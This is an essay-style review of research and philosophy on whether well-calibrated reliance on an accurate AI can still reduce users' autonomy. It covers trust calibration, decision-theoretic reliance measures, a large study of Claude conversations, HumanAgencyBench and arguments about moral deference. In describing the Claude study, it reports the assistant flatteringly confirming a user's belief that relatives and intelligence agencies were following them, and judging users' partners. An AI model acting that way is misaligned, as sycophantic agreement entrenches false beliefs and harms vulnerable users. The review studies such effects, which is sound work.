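# Whether accurate, well-calibrated reliance on AI can still be disempowering

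## What does it mean to rely on an AI exactly as much as it deserves?

People who make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge how much to rely on it. They can repeat a poor system's mistakes by following it everywhere, or make avoidable mistakes by ignoring a good one. Calibrated reliance, which means relying on an AI as much as its reliability on the task warrants, avoids both problems. Researchers who study how people work with machines have mostly treated this as the goal. This leaves open whether a person who reaches the goal can still lose something by it. The harm done by bad advice cannot settle that question, because the question concerns cases in which the AI is accurate and the user is right to trust it.

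Reliance here means following an AI's recommendation or letting it act instead of using one's own judgment. Overreliance is relying on an AI more than its reliability warrants, and underreliance is relying on it less than its reliability warrants.

### From autopilots to assistants

The vocabulary comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI still cites for its definitions, begins with examples of too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

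Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine influence trust, and trust influences the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do.

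Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when differences in capability produce comparable differences in trust. It has high specificity when it attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the system as a whole. A person who trusts an assistant to add up insurance premiums, but not to interpret the exclusions in a policy, has specific trust, and it may well be calibrated for both tasks.

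Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace how researchers have since extended the idea from the control room to medical diagnosis, law enforcement and investment, and most recently to language models that support personal, legal and medical decisions. They regard it as still the dominant framing of AI-assisted decisions, but complain that researchers adopted it in these settings without examining whether its assumptions hold there. In law, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies Lee and See's terms to generative AI but removes the attitude of trust from the definition of calibration. A lawyer counts as well calibrated when their confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do. This seems clearer, since the lawyer needs a correct estimate of the tool.

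### A calibrated model and a calibrated user

"Calibration" can also describe a property of the model. A model's confidence is calibrated when 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is separate from accuracy. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling its good answers from its bad ones because it is the same for every answer.

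Calibrated reliance is a property of the user, while calibrated confidence is a property of the model, and either can exist without the other. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from models that are now several generations old and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants read the model's explanation but did not see its internal confidence. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more likely to be correct. Participants therefore missed much of whatever information the models' internal confidence carried about their errors.

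Conversely, a user can be well calibrated about an AI that is poorly calibrated itself. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, based only on the confidence it displayed, and told them after each round whether it was. Participants whose AI overstated its confidence learned to discount it, improving from 55% correct judgments in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as participants whose AI had no such bias. But when the experimenters reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants never learned to adjust. The AI was wrong half the time by design, so the result bears only indirectly on reliance on an accurate one.

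Feedback probably mattered a good deal. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 AI predictions about skin lesions without revealing the true diagnoses, and calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. A model's own calibration can help too. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that well-calibrated confidence scores raised decision accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated scores raised it by only 2%. Both experiments included wrong AI output, so they show how people become calibrated but not what happens to them afterwards.

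### Judging reliance by the result or by the odds

Researchers usually judge whether someone relied on an AI to the right degree by whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and finds several competing measures, nearly all of which compare the user's choice with the correctness of the AI's advice. On the simplest measure, accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. About half of the studies use a finer measure, in which participants decide, see the AI's advice and decide again. The researchers count how often participants who started with the wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one, and how often those who started with the right answer resist the AI's wrong one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions alongside AI systems,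 reports low rates of both underreliance and overreliance. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out right.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is the wrong standard. Nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. By this standard, a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has bad luck has relied on the doctor inappropriately. Two cases that nobody could have told apart can also be judged differently. Suppose that two loan applications match in every detail and the AI predicts repayment for both. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate for the first loan but inappropriate for the second.

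Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when, and only when, one should expect it to do better than oneself. They imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time at some task and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, and the AI is wrong, the choice was a mistake by the outcome standard. It was still appropriate under strategy-graded reliance, which is surely the sensible verdict.

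Whether reliance is calibrated depends partly on what information goes into the expectation. The expectation might use only the past record of the AI and the user, or it might also include the particulars of the case. For example, an experienced photographer lets the camera set the exposure most of the time but overrides it in snow, where automatic exposure often goes wrong. The expectation might even include the AI's answer itself, if the user knows that the system seldom errs in one direction. Accepting the automatic exposure in snow can therefore be calibrated for a user who knows only the camera's track record, but overreliant for one who also knows about the snow.

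Raees and Papangelis would dispute part of this. In their view, a user who follows a highly accurate system on every decision may score well but is merely complying, not relying appropriately. This is hard to defend as a point about accuracy. A user who has no way to tell when the AI is wrong can't pick out its errors, and trying to do so will only make the results worse. But their objection may instead be that the compliant user does no judging. The outcome standard is poorly suited to expressing that objection, since a user who follows an AI that never errs gets a perfect score under it.

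### The decision-theoretic definition

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, gave researchers a way to compute the expectation standard. They were partly responding to a contradiction in the experimental literature. A person and an AI working together often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers applied the outcome standard to the same experiments, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

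The definition starts from a decision with a payoff, for instance one point for a correct answer. The user forms an answer, the AI gives one, and the user then submits one of the two. Where the answers agree there is nothing to choose between, so the reliance level γ counts only disagreements:

γ = Pr[follow the AI | AI and human disagree]

Guo and colleagues then put an ideally rational decision-maker in the user's place. This person knows how often each source is right in each kind of case and draws every inference that the evidence supports. If they had to use one source for every case, their expected payoff would be the rational baseline, R∅, which is the higher of the payoffs from the AI alone and the human alone. If they can choose case by case, they earn the rational benchmark, R, which is never lower than the baseline and is the most that any real user could expect. The difference,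 Δ = R − R∅, is how much pairing the person with the AI can add. The appropriate reliance level is the rate at which the rational decision-maker follows the AI when the human's and the AI's answers differ. A real user who follows the AI more often than that overrelies, and one who follows it less often underrelies.

A user can follow the AI at the right rate and still do it on the wrong occasions. To separate the two faults, Guo and colleagues add one more quantity, Rᵐ, the best expected payoff open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real user does but chooses the occasions perfectly. With B for the real user's payoff, the shortfall divides into two parts:

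reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

This division changes how we interpret experiments. In a study of law-school admission questions, the original researchers suspected overreliance when explanations of the AI's answers failed to improve people's results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it was discrimination loss, meaning that they accepted the advice on the wrong questions. The AI in this study made many errors, so the case illustrates the method but provides little evidence about accurate AI.

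### Two insurance plans

Suppose a user must predict which of two health insurance plans will cost them less over the coming year. The AI is right 90% of the time and the user 70%. Their errors are independent, and nothing about a particular comparison indicates who is right.

In 100 such comparisons, the user and the AI are both right in 63 and both wrong in 3. The AI alone is right in 27, and the user alone is right in 7. So they disagree in 34, and the AI is right in 27 of those, or about 79%. Since the rational decision-maker can't tell which 7 the user gets right, they follow the AI every time, and the appropriate reliance level is 1.

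A user who always decides alone gets 70 comparisons right, one who always follows the AI gets 90, and one who follows it in a random half of the disagreements gets 80. The baseline and the benchmark are both 90, so Δ is zero and the losses have to be stated in raw points rather than divided by Δ. The user who always decides alone loses 20 points, all from underreliance, and the user who always defers loses none.

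Suppose that in one comparison out of five the user knows a relevant fact that the AI lacks, such as an operation planned for the spring. The user is right 98% of the time in those cases and 63% in the rest, which still averages 70%, while the AI is right 90% of the time in both. The rational decision-maker now keeps the user's answer when the user has such a fact and follows the AI otherwise. The appropriate reliance level falls to about 93%, and the expected score rises to 91.6. A user who overrides the AI equally often, but in disagreements picked at random, has the right reliance level but scores about 88.6, losing 3 points to poor discrimination. Always deferring to the AI would score 90, which is 1.6 points below the rational decision-maker's score.

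So the framework of Guo and colleagues penalises deference exactly when the user has something to add that would improve the answers. Otherwise, total deference can be the recommended policy and count as no loss. Deference here means adopting a judgment because of who or what gave it, rather than because one has weighed the reasons for it. The user in the first version defers in this sense, because they take the AI's answer on the strength of its record, whatever they may think about deductibles.

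The same pattern appears in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI outperformed the participants so consistently that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained only marginally from consulting the human answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that people combine the AI's advice with their own information imperfectly. For example, they may count the same evidence twice when the AI has already taken it into account. In this model, if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, handing the decision over entirely eventually gives the best results. An ideally rational user would never do worse for having the extra information, so the case for handing over here depends on human error. In the insurance example, the user should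 defer even though they handle the advice correctly.

Guo and colleagues assume that the user forms an answer before consulting the AI, because otherwise there would be no disagreements to count. But at an appropriate reliance level of 1, that answer never changes what the user submits, so a user who noticed this could stop forming one and get the same score.

The mathematics is correct. The payoff in the example rewards correct answers, and total deference produces the most of them. The payoff could be changed to include a value for making the decision oneself, and Benk and Sokol object that the framework works only once someone has settled what the decision problem is. But the example as it stands has a checkable answer and an accurate AI, so if the deferring user loses anything, it is something other than money or correct answers.

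Well-calibrated reliance on AI might still reduce a person's autonomy, which is governing their life by their own values and judgments, or their agency, which is the capacity to form intentions and act on them effectively. A loss of either is disempowerment, although definitions differ on whether the person must also end up with a bad outcome. One alleged loss is deliberation, because the user no longer weighs the reasons for and against each plan before choosing. Another is ownership of the decision, which requires being able to give one's reasons for it, answer for it and recognise it as one's own. A user who gets good recommendations may also come to consider fewer of the plans open to them.

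## Do current measures of user disempowerment register accurate reliance?

A measure that detects only the effects of bad advice can't reveal whether people lose anything by relying on an AI exactly as much as its reliability warrants. So it matters what researchers count as disempowerment, and whether a loss could show up in their data when the AI was right.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are misaligned with their values. It counts a conversation as disempowering if it moves the person in any of these directions.

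Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when it shelters endangered species. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't see it that way. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express their position.

### What the Claude study found

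Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation makes one of these distortions possible. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The potential is there even if the doctor is excellent. It becomes *actualized* disempowerment only if the patient ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their values. The researchers looked for signs of actualized disempowerment in the transcripts, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

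A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as pure coding help, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each one from "none" to "severe" on the three axes. In a check of 350 gradings, its grade matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The table combines the study's rates with those in a summary by Anthropic.

| Axis | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
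|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Rates varied a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential on at least one axis, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

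In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, about 80% got a thumbs up. The share was higher where there was moderate or severe disempowerment potential on any of the three axes, and lower where there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. That drop is hard to interpret because the researchers identified those cases largely by the user's regret. People who had acted on false beliefs, mostly without knowing it, still gave high ratings.

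Much of this evidence bears only indirectly on accurate AI. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through flattering agreement, for instance by confirming a user's suspicion that relatives and intelligence agencies were following them. The other two axes are more relevant. Claude passed verdicts on users' partners and wrote complete scripts for messages to them. Some of those verdicts and scripts may have been good, but the study doesn't show how many, because the grading on these two axes did not cover the quality of the advice. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate, or even bound, how often accurate reliance is disempowering.

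### The calibrated user, axis by axis

A user who relies on an accurate AI to the right degree should do well on the first axis. In the earlier insurance example, following the AI corrects 27 of every 100 predictions the user makes and makes 7 correct ones wrong, so their beliefs become much more accurate overall.

Read literally, however, the definition makes each of the 7 conversations disempowering, even though the user had no way to pick them out and did nothing wrong. Fok and Weld raised the same problem about judging reliance by its results. One way to avoid it is to treat belief as a matter of degree. A user who thinks "the AI is probably right, at odds of about four to one" has an accurate belief even when the other plan turns out cheaper.

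The third axis is also fairly easy to pass. If the AI recommends the action that best fits the user's values and the user takes it, the action is aligned with those values. If the AI's public comment on the forest had expressed the person's position perfectly, the person would have passed, even without writing a word of it.

The second axis is harder to assess because "inauthentic" can mean two things. A value judgment might be inauthentic because it conflicts with what the person values. In that case, an AI that knows the person well and correctly tells them that the forest matters more to them than the jobs does no harm. A value judgment might also be inauthentic because someone else made it, in which case the AI's accuracy doesn't prevent the harm. Sharma and colleagues lean towards this second reading. They write that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which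 substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering the user "however well-intentioned".

Elsewhere they're clear that the definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. They say that deference is not in itself disempowering, since children rightly defer to parents and some adults choose to cede authority. They say the same about losing a skill, unless a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to live by their values. Someone who has GPS loses nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Yet when they explain why a person can be empowered in a world that frustrates their wishes, they write that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond". It's hard to hold both positions, because a user who always follows excellent advice has good outcomes whether or not they could still evaluate anything alone.

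This reflects a choice between two kinds of definition. An outcome-based definition counts people as disempowered when their beliefs, judgments or actions end up wrong, judged against the facts or their own values. A process-based definition counts them as disempowered when they didn't make the decisions themselves, however well things turned out. The outcome-based kind has the advantage of not treating every visit to a doctor as disempowering. But it implies that someone whose whole life is run by a perfect adviser is fully empowered, which many people would find hard to accept. A process-based definition avoids that implication, but its defenders have to explain why the process matters and how much delegation is too much.

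### Why good advice can still get a severe grade

Although the definition is mostly about outcomes, the grading instructions for value judgments and actions focus mostly on process. Sharma and colleagues told the grading model to look at how often the user handed over judgments or decisions, how high the stakes were, how confidently the AI spoke and whether the user pushed back. They told it to consider whether what the AI said was true only on the belief axis.

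One of the instructions' examples of severe potential is a user who asks "What do you think?" about their career, relationship, money and moral worth over 30 messages, and keeps replying that the AI is right and that they'll do as it suggests. The example includes no information about whether the answers were good. Another passage addresses accurate advice more directly. It describes an AI that tells someone to take a job because they said they value stability. The instructions don't classify this advice as distorting value judgments, but they still count it as potential distortion of action.

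Some of the instructions count against well-calibrated users in particular. Pushback lowers the grade, but in the simplest version of the insurance example, the user has no information that would justify pushing back. A user who overrode the AI at random would look more independent to the grader but choose the wrong plan more often. Saying "I trust your judgment more than mine" raises the grade, even though the AI's judgment is more reliable than this user's. However, several of the severe examples also describe people who can't get through a meal or a commute without consulting the AI, so a capable person who delegates widely might get a lower grade than they do.

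Sharma and colleagues could reply that this is what "potential" means. Handing over decisions exposes a person to harm if the AI is bad, and a measure of exposure needn't depend on whether it was bad this time. That is a reasonable way to screen for risk, since a user who delegates everything will be badly placed if the AI's quality drops. But it leaves the severe grade ambiguous when the AI's advice was accurate. The grade is a false alarm in those cases if disempowerment is about outcomes, but it may be detecting actual disempowerment if disempowerment is about process.

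Anthropic's summary of the study adds to the ambiguity. It repeats the outcome-based definition but also describes severe potential as a state in which the user's "autonomous judgment is fundamentally compromised", which is much closer to a process-based definition. Someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that the study measured loss of judgment directly.

### What the missing cases can show

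Sharma and colleagues detected no actualized distortion of value judgments in 1.5 million conversations. They counted a case only if a user adopted a value or moral stance from the AI and then, in the same conversation, expressed regret or disowned it because of the AI's influence. If the detector worked perfectly, this result would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 500,000 conversations contain such a case.

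The detector may be unreliable. The researchers found no genuine example to test it on during development, so they don't know how many cases it would miss. It evidently flagged something in the separate set of rated conversations, since they report ratings for such cases there, but without a confirmed example it is unclear what. Sharma and colleagues also note that users may regret a judgment months later, or tell a friend about it instead of Claude, and they say the result is not evidence of absence.

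Someone who lets an AI settle their moral questions, gets answers that fit their values and is content with the result has no reason to disown anything. The detector will find nothing whether this arrangement is harmless or a serious loss that the person doesn't notice. Finding nothing should therefore barely change anyone's view on whether accurate reliance is disempowering.

The cases of actualized action distortion are slightly more informative. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later said "it wasn't me", which sounds like a complaint about authorship, not only about results. But many of these messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel, so the study can't show whether anyone would have said this about a message that went well.

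### How other frameworks classify the problem

Other prominent frameworks treat loss of agency as a separate subject, but none of them measures it in users. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into a common classification. Under human-computer interaction, it lists "overreliance and unsafe use" separately from "loss of human agency and autonomy". The description of the second category does not require the AI to be wrong. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that diminish human control. This may leave people feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled".

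That separation is useful because it leaves room for a loss of agency without overreliance. It is not entirely clean, since Slattery and colleagues also write that overreliance can compromise autonomy. They put false beliefs, which are Sharma and colleagues' first axis, under misinformation, a different part of the classification. The repository is a catalogue, so it does not measure anything. Its entry on agency describes a process, delegation, and some outcomes that might follow.

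The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It classes risks to human autonomy as "systemic risks", along with labour-market effects, and reliability problems as "malfunctions". This classification also allows for autonomy risks from AI that works properly. The report has no measure of its own, so whether a given finding concerns outcomes or process depends on the underlying study.

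In work that Sharma and colleagues cite, Carina Prunkl distinguishes autonomy as authenticity, which means pursuing goals that are truly one's own, from autonomy as agency. Sharma and colleagues' definition covers authenticity much more than agency, and they state that situational disempowerment is not the same as diminished agency.

### Scoring the assistant instead of the user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how AI assistants behave. It defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action. One AI model wrote 500 simulated user messages for each of six behaviours, 25 assistants replied, and another model deducted points from each reply according to a fixed list of faults.

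| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting an unusual value that the user states, such as a fondness for palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision with a user who asks the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
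| Encourage Learning | Helping a student towards an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to act as, for example, the user's romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The most recent models in the test were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which newer models have since overtaken. These three scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, much better than older models. But on maintaining social boundaries, Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%, down from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models.

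The behaviour closest to this question is Defer Important Decisions. "Defer" here means that the assistant leaves the decision to the user, not that the user defers to the AI. The simulated user asks the assistant to make a choice, such as whether to quit a job, gives a reason why the assistant should decide, and promises to act on the answer. Assistants typically expressed hesitation but then made a recommendation. Average scores by developer ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's.

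Sturgeon and colleagues give two kinds of reason for penalising an assistant that decides for the user. One is that people should not rely on current models for a consequential decision after a single message. This concern about reliability would no longer apply if the assistant had enough information and was accurate. The other is that users should be the ultimate source of their own actions, which philosophers call sourcehood. That reason would still apply however accurate the assistant became. Since the score doesn't separate the two, a low score on this behaviour might indicate a threat to agency or only that the assistant answered too soon.

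An accurate assistant could therefore score well on correcting misinformation and badly on leaving decisions to the user. Neither score would measure what happened to a real person, because the test has no real users and ends after one reply. Human judges don't provide a firm standard either, since the 468 people who rated a sample of the replies agreed with one another only weakly (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Sturgeon and colleagues say the scores are for diagnosis and that developers should not treat them as targets.

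### An experiment that would isolate the harm

None of these measures separates the effect of users not deciding for themselves from the effect of bad advice. An experiment could separate them by holding accuracy and calibration fixed and varying only how much of the decision the user makes.

The insurance task would be suitable because its answers can be checked. All participants would first practise with an AI that is right 90% of the time, with feedback after every round, until they estimated its accuracy correctly and relied on it to the right degree. Some people might never learn to do this, as in Li and Steyvers's experiment. The researchers would have to exclude them before assigning anyone to a group, because excluding them later could make the groups differ for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

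They would then assign participants at random to one of three groups for several weeks of decisions:

- In the first group, the AI names the cheaper plan and the participant takes it.
- In the second, the AI sets out the likely costs under each plan but names no winner, and the participant chooses.
- In the third, participants see the same costs as the second group, but the AI has already named the plan that they will take.

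Keeping accuracy equal is the difficult part. If people who decide for themselves choose worse plans, any difference between the groups could be due to the plans. The researchers would need to run pilot tests, adjusting how the AI presents the costs until the second group also chose correctly 90% of the time. They could instead let the second group deliberate and then impose the AI's answer regardless. That would make accuracy exactly equal, but participants would soon realise that their deliberation made no difference, and it's doubtful that this counts as taking part in a decision. The second group also learns more about insurance than the first, so comparing it with the third separates the effect of deciding from the effect of having seen the reasons.

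Some weeks later, the researchers would ask all participants, now without the AI, to choose between unfamiliar plans, defend one of their earlier choices to someone who questions it, and list the alternatives they would consider next time. They should also ask whether participants regard the earlier choices as their own. The study would need roughly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation) between two groups.

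If the first group did worse than the second on these tests, accurate and calibrated reliance would have reduced its members' agency. If the third group did as badly as the first, the cause would be losing the decision, not lacking information. Finding no difference would be good evidence that the arrangement has no harmful effects, at least for this kind of task and over this length of time. It would not refute the view that handing over the decision is itself a loss of agency. The first group hands over its decisions by design, so on that view it has lost agency whatever the tests show, and the disagreement is about values.

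Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Sturgeon and colleagues ran an experiment like this, though both call for randomised trials. Sharma and colleagues cite two existing trials of sustained interaction with AI, by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being. Those trials randomly assigned participants, unlike the Claude study, but well-being differs from agency, since a person might lose the ability to make a choice alone and feel no worse.

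Sturgeon and colleagues suggest education trials built around their Encourage Learning behaviour, which would come closer to testing whether accurate reliance can be disempowering. Students could work with an assistant that gives correct answers or with one that guides them to the same answers. The comparison would bear on agency if the researchers also checked that both groups trusted their assistant to the right degree and ended up with equally good answers.

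Sharma and colleagues came across part of the contrast by accident. In a separate test, they had a model classify AI replies as disempowering or not. When they checked its work, they found pairs of replies with identical advice that the model had classified differently only because one added a phrase deferring to the user, such as "but you know best". No user was involved in the test, so it can't show whether such a phrase leaves a person any more in charge of the decision.

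## What is lost when an accurate adviser does the deliberating?

Experiments could test whether people reason worse after handing over their decisions, but not whether they have lost anything if they still reason just as well. Philosophers have debated that second question since at least the 1990s, mostly in connection with moral advice. They usually assume that the adviser is right and that the person asking has good grounds for trusting it, which makes their debate unusually relevant to calibrated reliance.

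Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app called Google Morals that reliably answers moral questions, such as whether the pleasure of a steak justifies the animal's suffering. Hardly anyone minds depending on Google Maps to get around New York, but many of the same people feel that something is wrong with depending on Google Morals. Howell asks what it could be, given that both apps are accurate.

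His claim is modest, since he thinks people should often defer, and usually should when they can't learn the right answer any other way. He compares this to using a flathead screwdriver when no Phillips is available, which is the right choice even though a Phillips would be better. He also counts a belief as deferential only while it depends on the adviser's word. Someone who takes the app's answer, thinks it over and comes to believe it for the reasons behind it is no longer deferring.

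The unease may have a simpler source. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira (2015) suggest that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, the suspicion should disappear when the adviser is better placed. Howell reports that his doesn't, even when he stipulates that the app is reliable. It's hard to know how much weight to give his reaction, because nobody has used a moral adviser with a proven record, and people may carry their ordinary suspicions into the thought experiment without noticing.

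### Knowing the answer without knowing why

The best-known argument against moral deference comes from Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). A person who accepts the right answer from a reliable adviser may know that it is right without understanding why. Hills treats this understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones.

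In Howell's example, someone asks the app whether it is wrong to cause pain to animals that can't reason, and the answer is yes. They may still have no idea whether it is wrong to cause pain to animals that have no conception of themselves, because they don't know why the first answer is correct. Similarly, a user who knows only that one health insurance plan will be cheaper can't tell whether that will still be true after their prescriptions change.

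Hills concludes from this that ordinary adults have strong reasons not to take moral claims on trust, even from experts, though she allows for exceptions. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts her point about understanding but denies that this conclusion follows. It argues that ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't give anyone understanding, and that a person who takes the answer now can work out the reasons later, and will then at least be working towards the right answer.

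Users can also ask the adviser for its reasons. Hills doubts that testimony can pass on understanding, but Howell thinks people can learn from testimony why something is wrong, just as they can learn that it is wrong. Howell seems right about many ordinary reasons. A user who knows what a deductible is, and learns that one plan is cheaper because its deductible is lower, can usually apply that reason when choosing a plan next year.

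A further difficulty for the argument is that much of the value of being able to handle new cases comes from having to face them alone, and someone with an accurate AI always available can simply ask again. But they can't so easily hand over noticing that there is something to ask about. Howell remarks in a note that even someone who wanted to defer on every moral question would have to recognise one when it came up, which takes a good deal of moral sensitivity. This hardly matters with insurance, since the renewal notice arrives every year. It matters more when a friend has gone quiet because of a careless remark, since realising that the remark was careless is most of what the user has to work out.

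Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, objects that understanding is difficult to achieve, so the strength of Hills's argument for thinking for oneself depends on a person's chances of achieving it. People would have weak reasons to think for themselves about hard questions such as torture, and less educated people would have weaker reasons than philosophers. Knutzen finds this implausible and wants a reason that applies to nearly everyone. However, trying to understand may simply be more worthwhile for some people and some questions than for others. If so, people lose the least understanding by relying on an accurate adviser when they had little chance of understanding the question themselves.

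### Beliefs that don't connect with a person's character

Howell thinks the loss of understanding is only part of the problem, and he illustrates this with two invented characters. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He gets his basic judgments, such as that unnecessary pain is bad, from Google Morals, and from there he can explain and justify anything. Ursula has no theory and is poor at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it. Ursula seems the better moral agent, even though she mostly lacks the understanding Hills describes and Urkel has it.

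Howell argues that a virtue such as generosity combines belief, motivation and feeling. A generous person believes that they should give, is moved to give, and feels glad rather than robbed afterwards, and each of these supports the others. A belief taken from an adviser comes without the motivation or the feeling. He compares it to learning from a knowledgeable friend that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera. Someone told this may know that the opera is great but have no wish to hear it and feel nothing when they do.

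Gary, the character closest to a calibrated user, has moral intuitions but doesn't trust them. He worries that he would make some subtle mistake even if he studied ethics, so he consults Google Morals whenever he can and does what it recommends. He has compared his own reliability with the app's and acted accordingly. Howell grants that this is reflective and responsible, and that Gary's wish to get things right is a virtue. But when Gary gives money away, the gift reflects that wish rather than generosity. If this is a defect, a person can have it while relying on the app exactly as much as they should.

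It is less clear that the defect is a form of disempowerment. Howell himself denies that deference undermines autonomy. Gary freely chooses to consult the app and remains free to ignore its answer. Everyone's beliefs depend on outside influences, so if dependence alone destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. This is a good reply to the charge that Gary isn't acting freely, but a weaker one if autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and judgments, because Gary can freely choose an arrangement under which few of his moral judgments are his own.

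Howell also predicts that deferential beliefs will stay isolated and get in the way of developing virtues, but he offers no data for this. The opposite could also happen. Someone who visits a lonely uncle every week because an app recommended it may come to like the visits, and after a year may go for reasons unrelated to the app. Howell accepts that children acquire good character largely because adults encourage some behaviour and discourage the rest. He doesn't explain why accurate advice couldn't sometimes do the same for an adult.

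How long someone defers probably matters more than whether they defer at first. Knutzen imagines learning from someone that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction. There is little wrong with accepting this on trust at first, but it would be disappointing to still believe it 20 years later only because that person said so. It would not be disappointing if the belief were about how far arctic foxes range. Knutzen concludes that occasional deference does little harm, especially if people return to the question later, and that the problem is deferring indefinitely about large parts of one's moral life. Knutzen's standard is more useful than Hills's for thinking about AI because it gives people no reason to refuse good advice when they need it.

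### When working it out is the point

*Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives a reason to judge for oneself that doesn't depend on understanding or virtue. People who look at a painting try to judge it correctly, and experts judge better than they do, yet most people think they should look for themselves instead of adopting an expert's verdict. Nguyen explains this by arguing that appreciating art is like playing a game. Players try to win, but many play for the sake of playing. Similarly, people try to judge art correctly because they value the absorbing activity of trying. Deferring to an expert skips that activity, as looking up the answer to a crossword does.

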